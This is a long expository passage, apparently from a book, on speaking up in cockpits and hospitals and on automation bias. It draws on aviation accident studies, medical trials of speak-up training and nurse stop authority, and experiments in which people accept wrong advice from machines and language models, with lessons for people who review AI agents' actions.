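Recordings of accidents can't show how often warnings work, because they leave out the flights that a warning saved. If crews had spoken up on 17,000 flights in serious danger and 170 had crashed, 99% of those flights would have survived. If crews had spoken up on only 340 such flights and 170 had crashed, half would have survived. Researchers with only the crash recordings would see the same 170 transcripts in both cases.

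Noort and colleagues acknowledge that they have nothing to compare the accidents with, because airlines closely guard data on normal flights and near misses. Their study therefore shows that speaking up can fail to prevent an accident, but not that it usually fails. Simulator experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the danger in advance and count the successes too. In the 1971 study, about three-quarters of the flights did not hit the ground.

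### Crew resource management

After Portland, airlines began training crews in teamwork. This training is now called crew resource management (CRM). According to the FAA, United was the first to adopt it, in 1981, two years after a NASA workshop. Other airlines soon followed, and regulators later required it. Junior crew members learn to question a decision and argue for a safer one, and captains learn to ask for and use what their crew know. Researchers have since run trials of training medical staff to speak up.

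The NTSB describes the FAA's guidance on a full programme, in which crews first learn the ideas in a classroom. They then practise regularly as complete crews in a simulator and watch video of their own performance. Instructors and managers reinforce the same behaviour in everyday flying. According to the guidance, the better attitudes people show after the first course tend to fade without refresher training.

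Noort and colleagues expected the recordings to show crews speaking up more and listening better after 1981. They found that crews listened better but spoke up about safety less. One of their two explanations is that people who get a proper response don't need to repeat themselves. On United 173, the two junior crew members brought up the fuel at least five times before the first engine failed. If the captain had worked out how many minutes of fuel remained when they first mentioned it, they wouldn't have needed to bring it up again.

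The other explanation is that CRM prevented some accidents. If the crews it saved were the ones who spoke up most readily, the remaining accidents would involve quieter crews. Safety voice would then fall in the accident recordings even if it had risen on ordinary flights.

Either account is possible, but the recordings can't show that CRM caused the change. Airlines introduced it at different times, so 1981 is only an approximate dividing line, and aircraft also changed greatly over the same decades. The published statistics for the improvement in listening contain a mismatch similar to the one in the comparison of juniors and captains. The decline in safety voice has stronger statistical support. For an employer, a falling number of objections is as hard to interpret as a low override rate, because reviewers may have given up or their supervisors may have started to act on the first objection.

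The change over time appeared only among airlines from countries with low power distance, where people are less likely to accept unequal power as normal or legitimate. Noort and colleagues measured power distance with Geert Hofstede's national index. Where the index was 50 points higher, the odds that a junior's turn contained a warning were about a third lower, while captains voiced more concerns. A course that encourages juniors to challenge their captain may therefore have less effect where staff regard deference as proper. However, Noort and colleagues knew only where each airline was registered, not where its pilots came from.

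Juniors in high-power-distance countries spoke up less, but when they did, their captains were not noticeably more likely to dismiss them. Noort and colleagues suggest that speaking up is a more extreme step in these cockpits, so it may be harder to ignore. Juniors there may also have expected a worse response than they would have received.

### Responding well to a warning

Noort's scoring treats every disagreement as poor listening, even when the person raising the alarm is mistaken. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) correct this in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, a study of 45 transcripts from near misses as well as crashes. They conclude that effective listeners act on a warning or try to understand it, while ineffective ones dismiss it or give it only token attention.

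In *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025), the same researchers turned this into a coding scheme with six categories: implementing what the speaker asks, declining to do so, questioning, elaborating, dismissing and token listening. A captain who considers a warning and explains why he won't act on it can count as a good listener. Coders applied the categories fairly consistently, with agreement of 0.73 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

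The captain's "Okay" on United 173 fits the description of token listening. If he had asked "How many minutes is that?", he would have learned how long the flight engineer's 3,000 pounds of fuel would last. The accounts clerk could be in the flight engineer's position if she tells her supervisor that two supplier records have different bank details. She may not know what the difference means, but a supervisor who asks which payments are due could find out before the money goes to the wrong firm.

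In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) extended the work to 412 aviation incidents. She found that good listening helped crews recover an accurate picture of their situation, which made the outcome less severe. Comparing incidents of differing severity is more informative than studying crashes alone, but it still leaves out flights where a warning prevented any incident. Crews may also listen better when they have more time and a less damaged aircraft, and both would make a mild outcome more likely however well the crew listened.

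## Trials of ways to make juniors speak up and stop work

Medicine has better evidence than aviation on what makes juniors speak up. Medical researchers have sometimes randomly assigned participants to an intervention and then staged the same error for everyone, whereas accident recordings can't show whether crew resource management made pilots speak up. Most of the medical studies train the person who should object, but at least one changed the senior's behaviour instead. Some hospitals have also let nurses stop a doctor's work.

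These remedies act on different steps of a check. Training is mainly meant to get people to object once they have noticed a danger. A senior who invites questions may also get them to object, and is more likely to listen when they do. Stop authority is a rule that lets a junior halt work without first persuading anyone senior.

### A workshop for anaesthetists

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a randomised trial of training for 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions, who were attending a compulsory course on handling crises at a simulation centre. Before a simulated operation, 35 of them took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. The other 36 took it afterwards, and the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2014), lists a resuscitation session as their substitute.

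The workshop combined a lecture, discussion and role-play. It taught the two-challenge rule, which tells people to raise a concern again if it gets no proper answer, and then to take stronger action. It also taught participants to pair "advocacy and inquiry" by stating a worry and asking how the other person sees it.

Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room* describes three staged events. The surgeon fell asleep during the operation, a nurse switched on a speakerphone at a bad moment, and a fellow anaesthetist ordered the wrong treatment for air in the patient's veins. Trained raters assessed whether each participant spoke up. The workshop made no statistically significant difference in any event.

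The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, note that only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist. If a quarter of untrained people speak up, training would have to raise that share to about 56% for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the trial would usually miss a rise to 40%.

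In discussions after the simulation, the anaesthetists most often blamed their silence on uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes of other team members, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and expected repercussions. Uncertainty relates to expertise, and expected repercussions are the F in the reviewer's threshold. Familiarity was also among the five things they most often said had helped them speak up, so knowing a colleague well seems to make speaking up easier in some cases and harder in others.

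Participants also said that having a set formula for speaking up helps. But those who had just learned one did no better than those who hadn't, so participants' opinions are weak evidence of what actually helps.

These anaesthetists were fully qualified, not juniors, and the nurse with the speakerphone did not outrank them, yet O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that they were less likely to speak up to her. Fear of a superior can't explain that. They may have thought the speakerphone was too trivial to mention. A junior reviewer has more to fear, and a short workshop doesn't change what her supervisor will do if she is wrong.

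### Other training studies

O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to help healthcare staff speak up or feel safe doing so. The results were mixed, and few of the studies objectively measured what people did. Pian-Smith and colleagues used simulations much like Raemer's and found that anaesthetists spoke up more after training. However, the researchers had told participants to expect chances to practise speaking up, which staff on an ordinary shift would not expect.

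O'Connor and colleagues showed new doctors videos of senior physicians recalling times when they had struggled to assert themselves as interns. Trained interns had more positive attitudes to speaking up to seniors than interns surveyed before the training, but their behaviour in practical exercises did not improve significantly. Thomas and colleagues got the most encouraging result. In a simulated resuscitation, their trained participants asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more often than a control group did. These habits are useful, but they are easier for a junior than telling a senior that an order is wrong.

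*Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) cites five reviews of communication training, none of which found that the training works consistently.

Some recent studies still measure what people report about themselves. *Development and Evaluation of a "Speak-Up" Program for Patient Safety* (Jeong and Kim, 2025) compared 28 Korean nursing students from one university, who practised in virtual reality, with 28 from another, who discussed written scenarios. Both groups rated themselves higher on a five-question scale afterwards, with no significant difference between them. Every student had some training, so the study can't show that either version works better than none.

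The review *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* includes a Swiss randomised trial by Stutz and colleagues that compared simulation with video training for operating-room staff. Neither kind of training made staff feel significantly safer about taking interpersonal risks, but the simulation group reported more willingness to speak up. That result deserves little weight because it measures only stated willingness, as Hofling's questionnaire for nurses did.

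### A surgeon with two scripts

The randomised trial *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, 2014) changed the senior's behaviour rather than the juniors'. The 55 medical students first learned two steps on a surgical simulator, burning the tissue and then cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation to remove a fallopian tube.

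For 28 of the students, the surgeon followed an encouraging script with lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise the same. At one point the surgeon told the student to cut without burning first. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut.

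Of the encouraged students, 23 of 28 (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) of the discouraged ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 27 to 70 percentage points, and even the low end would be a large effect for a few spoken sentences.

The trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. If most surgeons already behave neutrally, the benefit of an encouraging script depends on how often students speak up to them. The script would add little if that rate is about 75%, but a great deal if it is only 35%.

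The students were also well placed to notice the mistake, because they had just practised the correct order of steps. They were the ones cutting, so they could prevent the error by not making the cut. The check could therefore fail almost only because a student didn't object. A kinder supervisor would make less difference to an accounts clerk who notices only half of an AI agent's errors. With a working reject button, she would stop 15% of errors if she objected to 30% of those she noticed, and 41% if she objected to 82%.

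A senior's manner may also affect whether juniors notice problems. Cheney's *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance* reports on a simulated haemorrhage in which trainee anaesthetists performed worse with an impatient surgeon than a control group without one.

Nobody knows how long the effect of a script lasts. The students met the surgeon only once, whereas Foushee's co-pilots had learned to hesitate over years. A hospital would also have to persuade its real surgeons to keep encouraging questions on bad days, including after a junior had stopped them for no good reason. The trial didn't test unjustified stops, because every student received a wrong order.

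### Nurses who could stop a catheter insertion

Doctors in intensive care often put a thin tube, called a central venous catheter, into a large vein near the heart. If they skip a hygiene step, bacteria can enter the blood and kill the patient. *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) describes how a surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore gave nurses the power to stop the procedure.

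For two weeks, nurses filled in a checklist while doctors inserted or exchanged catheters. The doctors, who didn't know about the checklist, followed every rule in 16 of 26 procedures. In the other ten, they did not clean their hands. The unit's leaders then told the doctors about the checklist and told the nurses to stop any non-emergency procedure that broke the rules. If the doctor refused to correct the mistake, the nurse was to page the senior physician in charge.

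At first, nurses objected that it wasn't their job to police doctors, and the trainee doctors feared losing credibility if a nurse corrected them. The leaders met both groups and presented the checklist as a matter of patient safety and teamwork. In the first month, nurses intervened in 12 of 38 procedures.

Those figures suggest, very roughly, that nurses acted on four in five of the violations they saw. If doctors had kept breaking rules at the earlier rate, nurses would have seen about 15 violations in 38 procedures, and they intervened 12 times. The earlier rate comes from only 26 procedures, so the expected number could be anywhere from 9 to 22. Doctors who knew about the checklist probably also took more care. But even 12 out of 22 is far better than one in 11 or 12, the rate among Hofling's nurses who noticed the overdose. The estimate leaves out violations that nurses missed, because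 both counts include only what they noticed.

Nurses told the researchers that they felt more comfortable intervening because the checklist had set an expectation, which made an unpleasant encounter with the doctor less likely. The rule thus lowered F in the reviewer's threshold. It also reduced the expertise they needed, since a nurse doesn't have to know how to insert a catheter to see that a doctor hasn't washed his hands. The equivalent for the housing charity's clerk would be a rule to reject any merger of records with different bank details.

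Infections in the unit fell to zero by the end of 2002, but nurses' authority to stop doctors was the last of five changes. The hospital introduced staff education in February 1999. That June, the unit added a cart holding all the supplies that doctors had previously collected from eight places. Staff later began asking every day whether each catheter could come out, and the unit introduced the checklist in November 2001. Nurses gained that authority in December 2001, when most of the period in which infections fell had already passed.

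### From one hospital to Michigan and England

Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) extended the Johns Hopkins approach to 108 intensive-care units, nearly all in Michigan, in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*. Staff stopped doctors who broke the rules, except in emergencies. According to The Hospitalist's *Prevention of Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infections*, nurses held this power. Within three months, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one day on which one patient has a catheter) to zero. A median of zero means that at least half of the units had no infections in a given quarter, though the others could still have had infections.

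The programme had many other parts. Units trained their staff, stocked carts, discussed daily whether to remove catheters, received regular reports of their infection rates and worked on their general safety culture. The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, a better skin disinfectant that could prevent infections even if nurses never spoke up. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits, and six weeks after the letter 64% had it in their carts.

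Pronovost and colleagues had no control group. They couldn't randomise because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date, and they collected no data from units outside the programme. Of the 103 units that reported results, 48 had no figures from before the programme began. The researchers also didn't observe whether staff followed the procedures, so they can't say how often nurses stopped anyone. As evidence that the effect was real, they point out that the fall lasted for 18 months and that researchers had seen nothing similar outside Michigan at the time.

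Between 2009 and 2011, England tried to repeat Michigan's success. Bion, Richardson and colleagues, in *'Matching Michigan'*, brought units into the programme in four groups at different times, which let them compare participating units with those still waiting. Infections in adult units fell by 60%, to almost the same rate as in Michigan. But infections did not fall faster after staff were trained, and infections patients caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend.

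Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, spent about 910 hours observing 19 of the English units, 17 of which were in the programme. Units waiting to join had improved as quickly as those taking part, perhaps because the government had been pressing hospitals to control infections for years. Only eight of the 17 understood that someone should fill in the checklist during the insertion, and only two consistently did so. The others either didn't use a checklist reliably or treated it as paperwork to complete afterwards, when it was too late to stop anything. The English programme therefore provides little evidence about whether authority to stop work is effective, because few units seem to have used it as intended.

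In some units, seniors still set the rules. One junior doctor described wearing only gloves to insert catheters because a consultant, the most senior grade of hospital doctor, did it that way and would make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected. In another unit, a nurse said that staff could now tell junior doctors, "You will gown up! You will put a mask on!" She said the order came as much from the lead consultant as from the nurses. The one unit that the programme transformed chose senior nurses as its first observers, and its consultants had nurses watch them insert catheters too.

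Marsteller, Sexton and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 35 American hospitals, with 45 intensive-care units, to start a programme similar to Michigan's in either March or October 2007. Their paper, *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line-associated bloodstream infections*, provides the randomised evidence that the Michigan programme lacked.

| Study | Comparison | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days, before | After |
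|---|---|---|---|
| Berenholtz and colleagues | One unit with all five changes | 11.3 | 0 |
| | Another unit with education only, not randomised | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Pronovost and colleagues | Before and after, no control group | 7.7 (mean) | 1.4 (mean) |
| Bion and colleagues | Staggered start, not randomised | 3.7 | 1.48 |
| Marsteller and colleagues | Hospitals randomised to start early | 4.48 | 1.33 |
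| | Hospitals randomised to start late | 2.71 | 2.16 |

After adjustment for other differences, the infection rate in the early hospitals was about a fifth of the rate in the late ones, though the confidence interval runs from 6% to 57%. The late hospitals also reached a low rate after running the programme for a year. This is good evidence that the whole package prevents infections, but it doesn't show what any one part contributes.

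Added staff checks have also coincided with fewer infections elsewhere. *Effectiveness of enhanced check during acute phase* covers six units where nurses checked how doctors inserted catheters and doctors checked how staff maintained the catheters. The infection rate fell from 10.24 to 6.33, but this was again a before-and-after comparison of several changes at once.

Researchers could isolate the effect of stop authority by randomly choosing which nurses may halt an insertion in units that already have the cart, the training and the checklist. They would need to count violations as well as infections, because infections are too rare to show much about a single nurse's decision.

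### Someone else to call

Authority to stop work suits a procedure with a short list of rules. Many disputes depend on judgement, and in those a junior may need a more senior ally. Sur and colleagues describe a patient at an American hospital who received dofetilide, a heart drug, despite an abnormal heart tracing that showed it was dangerous for them. Nurses and pharmacists noticed the problem and emphatically warned the cardiologist, who insisted on the drug. The patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. More training in speaking up would not have helped, because the staff had spoken up and the cardiologist overruled them.

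The hospital responded with an escalation pathway, a list of people whom staff can call in turn when a doctor dismisses their concern. Every department head supported it. The pathway helps with the third step of the check, because staff can now take a concern to someone else when one senior refuses to listen. It doesn't halt the treatment by itself, so the nurse still has to reach someone in time.

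About a year after the launch, the researchers began surveying nursing staff. Of 128 respondents, 89 had at some point feared that a doctor or other provider might harm a patient, and 48 of those had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact beyond that person and their own supervisor. About a quarter of all respondents said they had used the pathway, but nearly half were unsure how to use it, even though every unit had received training. The copies of the pathway displayed at nursing stations left out the telephone numbers, which only supervisors carried.

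Only about 9% of those invited replied, and they may have been unusually interested in safety. The researchers have no records of actual calls or patient outcomes, so the evidence for the pathway is weaker than even that from the uncontrolled catheter studies. Two respondents raised specific worries about what happens after a report. One always feared retaliation, but wrote that the provider in the most recent incident had not retaliated, "which makes me trust this provider more."

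## Experiments in which a machine gives the wrong advice

The nurses, pilots and trainees who kept quiet usually risked offending a senior. A volunteer who overrules a computer in a laboratory runs no such risk, so the personal penalty for a needless stop, F, is close to zero. If volunteers still let the computer's errors through, fear of a superior can't be the reason.

Psychologists began running such experiments in the 1990s, as airlines put more automated aids in their cockpits. The aids were primitive by today's standards, but people using them made the two kinds of error that make up automation bias. Researchers have since found similar errors in people using medical AI and language models.

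### Missed events and wrong instructions

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

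Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Missing something because the machine didn't flag it is called an omission error. Following a machine's wrong instruction is called a commission error, and students with the aid did this an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65%. Only one of them resisted all six wrong instructions.

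Lack of expertise can't explain these results, because the correct reading was on the same screen. The students also underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who said it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, though that correlation doesn't show whether this view or the errors came first.

Students who used the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid helped on the many occasions when it was right. An employer who measured only total accuracy would see this improvement but not that the students had become a poor check on the aid.

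The accounts clerk would make a commission error if she approved the merger of the roofer and the scaffolder even though their bank details differ. She would make an omission error if the agent showed her a short list of doubtful pairs that left out the roofer and she looked no further.

### A second person and a reminder to verify

Skitka's next experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The pairs did no better than the individuals. Individuals missed 31% of unannounced events on average, so two people working independently should both have missed only about 10%. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, as a colleague with other duties would, and each student may have relied on the other to watch the gauges.

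Showing half the students the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did training that told students they must verify each instruction. Only teaching students about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them helped. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the other students. A line on a permission prompt asking the user to review carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

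### Making people accountable

People who expect to justify their decisions have more to lose from a missed error, so their M is higher. In a laboratory study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, but only among students who were not accountable for their results.

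Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had less success with airline pilots in *Automation Bias*, where making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

The difference may be because students have little at stake until an experimenter gives them something, whereas pilots are already responsible for an aircraft. An employer can easily tell reviewers that they are accountable, but may not be able to make them feel accountable. Accountability also doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

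### Radiologists with and without experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects people from a machine's mistakes. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what doctors do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the number of radiologists at each level of experience.

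| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | 95% confidence interval when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 10% to 29% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 17% to 33% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 34% to 57% |

Experience made a large difference only when the AI was wrong. If the AI were wrong in 2% of cases and the radiologists behaved the same way, the least experienced would catch less than half as many of its errors as the most experienced, but they would still get 78.5% of ratings right overall, compared with 81.6%. A hospital manager looking at those totals could reasonably conclude that juniors were almost as good and much cheaper.

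The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, still got most of the misleading cases wrong. Every mammogram came with a rating, so the experiment can't show how many of those cases they would have got right unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product, so the figures may not carry over to real clinics.

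Later research also suggests that expertise reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online volunteers answered questions about tutoring. When an AI gave them a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the volunteers 75.5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than more expert colleagues do.

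Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians enough evidence to discover an AI's mistake. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to it. After each decision, they saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. But the physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, and they rated the drug as more effective for the first group.

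In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, seven in ten patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was zero. The physicians rated it 68 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the rest. Because they followed the labels, they treated fewer of the supposedly less sensitive patients and saw fewer of them recover after treatment, which made the labels look right. The physicians had no other information about the patients or the AI, whereas doctors in practice would have more.

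### An AI that got steadily worse

A system can also be reliable when reviewers first use it and deteriorate later. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of this problem, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero. By Neely's account, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

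A physician who copied every AI answer in the last block would have got every case wrong, so the physicians must have rejected the AI's answer more often than not. Yet only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Most of the physicians evidently disagreed with the AI repeatedly without concluding that it was broken. A reviewer who did the same at work would stop some errors but wouldn't warn anyone to switch the system off.

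One group had to form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think instead of quickly accepting an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from safety practices such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine. In earlier experiments, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI, but people found the most effective versions frustrating.

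Cognitive forcing, which here meant judging the heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer, did not improve the physicians' performance. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians, some of that gap may be due to chance, so the result is stronger evidence that the technique didn't help than that it did harm.

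Forming a judgement first helps only if the judgement is good. In the last block, the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, so the physicians' first impressions may often have been wrong. A physician whose wrong impression matched the AI's wrong answer would have taken the match as confirmation. The researchers would need each physician's first answer to test this explanation. The study tested only one skill, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

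Cognitive forcing has failed elsewhere too. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds did not reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about a patient's risk of violence. It also cites five studies, totaling 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The clerk would therefore probably gain more from seeing the bank details side by side than from having to judge a merger before seeing the agent's proposal.

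### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice.

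Doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. Half the cases in the flawed group had correct advice, so the wrong advice probably lowered scores on the other half by closer to 28 points. All the doctors had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that a serious problem remained afterwards.

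A reviewer who isn't sure can still be useful by saying so and passing the case to someone who knows more. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that AI advice makes people much less likely to do this. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six obscure questions about films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose a language model and questions that it almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it.

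In another experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. The researchers also tried paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one. With AI advice, these participants got only 17% of the questions right and answered "I don't know" to 2%, so on average they lost money. They would have lost nothing by answering "I don't know" every time. In a further experiment, reminding people of the payments before each question helped a little. With AI advice, 8% of their answers were "I don't know", still far below the 41% without the advice.

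In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with a language model told to argue for a particular answer. Some people got a model that was always right, and others got one that was always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

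Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes one of their experiments, in which half of 450 participants received immediate feedback and a 20-cent bonus for correct answers. This half rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the other half. Because the same participants received both the feedback and the bonus, the experiment can't separate their effects, but the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback accounted for some of the difference.

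Feedback did not help the physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues, probably because it was harder to interpret. Jones's participants learned directly that an answer was wrong, but the physicians saw only whether each patient recovered and would have had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients to spot the faulty labels. A clerk who approves a bad merger gets even less feedback, since she may hear nothing for months. Testers could give her clearer feedback by seeding errors and telling her immediately which ones she missed.

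### Rejecting good advice

People also reject machine advice that is correct, and experiments that use only wrong advice can't detect this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and it had been right in about two-thirds of those.

These figures imply that participants rejected 39% of the AI's wrong advice and 28% of its right advice. Someone who rejected the same share of the advice overall, but at random, would have rejected 30.5% of each kind. The participants therefore had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. Following the AI every time would have given 75% accuracy, whereas the participants were right in at most 64% of cases. Urging them to be more sceptical would probably have lowered their accuracy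 further.

Some participants could also see that the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. They followed its advice more often, even though the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Seeing that the two assessments disagreed did not change people's decisions. A reviewer might similarly treat several green ticks on an agent's screen as independent evidence when they all come from the same faulty record.

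Physicians underuse good advice too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* discusses a 2024 trial in which physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone did much better than either group. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

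A reviewer and a machine together may be less accurate overall but still safer, if the reviewer stops a few disastrous errors while causing many harmless delays. On the charity's figures, preventing one misdirected payment would justify up to 99 needless stops. But these experiments mostly counted every wrong answer equally, so they can't show whether people are better at catching the errors that matter most.

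### What was at stake for the participants

The machine had no authority over the reviewer's job in any of these experiments. No manager had bought the system and wanted it used, and participants could reject its advice without falling behind a daily target or asking permission. They therefore failed mostly because they did not notice an error or did not believe the evidence against the machine. In a workplace, fear and haste can add to these problems.

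Real reviewers have some advantages over these volunteers. They may know their own records well, care about the people an error would hurt, and learn a system's weaknesses over months of use. But they may meet errors much less often than one case in four, which makes it more tempting to approve without looking. In these experiments the machine only gave advice and the person entered the answer, whereas a reviewer of an AI agent, such as a developer overseeing a coding agent, approves or rejects an action the agent is about to take.

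## Nurses, insurance staff and job-centre clerks allowed to overrule an algorithm

Hospitals, insurers and governments that use algorithms often say that their staff make the final decision. But an employee who departs from the algorithm may have to argue with a supervisor or write a justification, and may miss a target. The volunteers in the laboratory faced none of these consequences. *How Context Matters*, a paper on Polish job centres, points out that earlier research on overreliance focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected the conditions they work in.

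### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment, so many American hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may have it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (early 2026) reports that Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, disagreed with one such warning. An elderly woman had arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse followed protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids.

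Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly. He warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

Every step of the check worked, but the third worked only because a doctor happened to be nearby. Hart could refuse to give the fluids but couldn't prescribe anything else, and the charge nurse he had to convince was following the hospital's own rules. If the doctor had been in another room, the patient might have waited for treatment while the two nurses argued, or the charge nurse might have found someone else willing to give the fluids. The alert also made it harder for Hart to object than in an ordinary disagreement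 between colleagues, because under the protocol its prediction was already an order.

This is one incident, told mainly from the nurse's side, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. Journalists are more likely to hear about refusals that turned out well than about nurses who ignored a correct alert. The hospital would not discuss the case, but told Scientific American that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

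### False alarms and useful alarms

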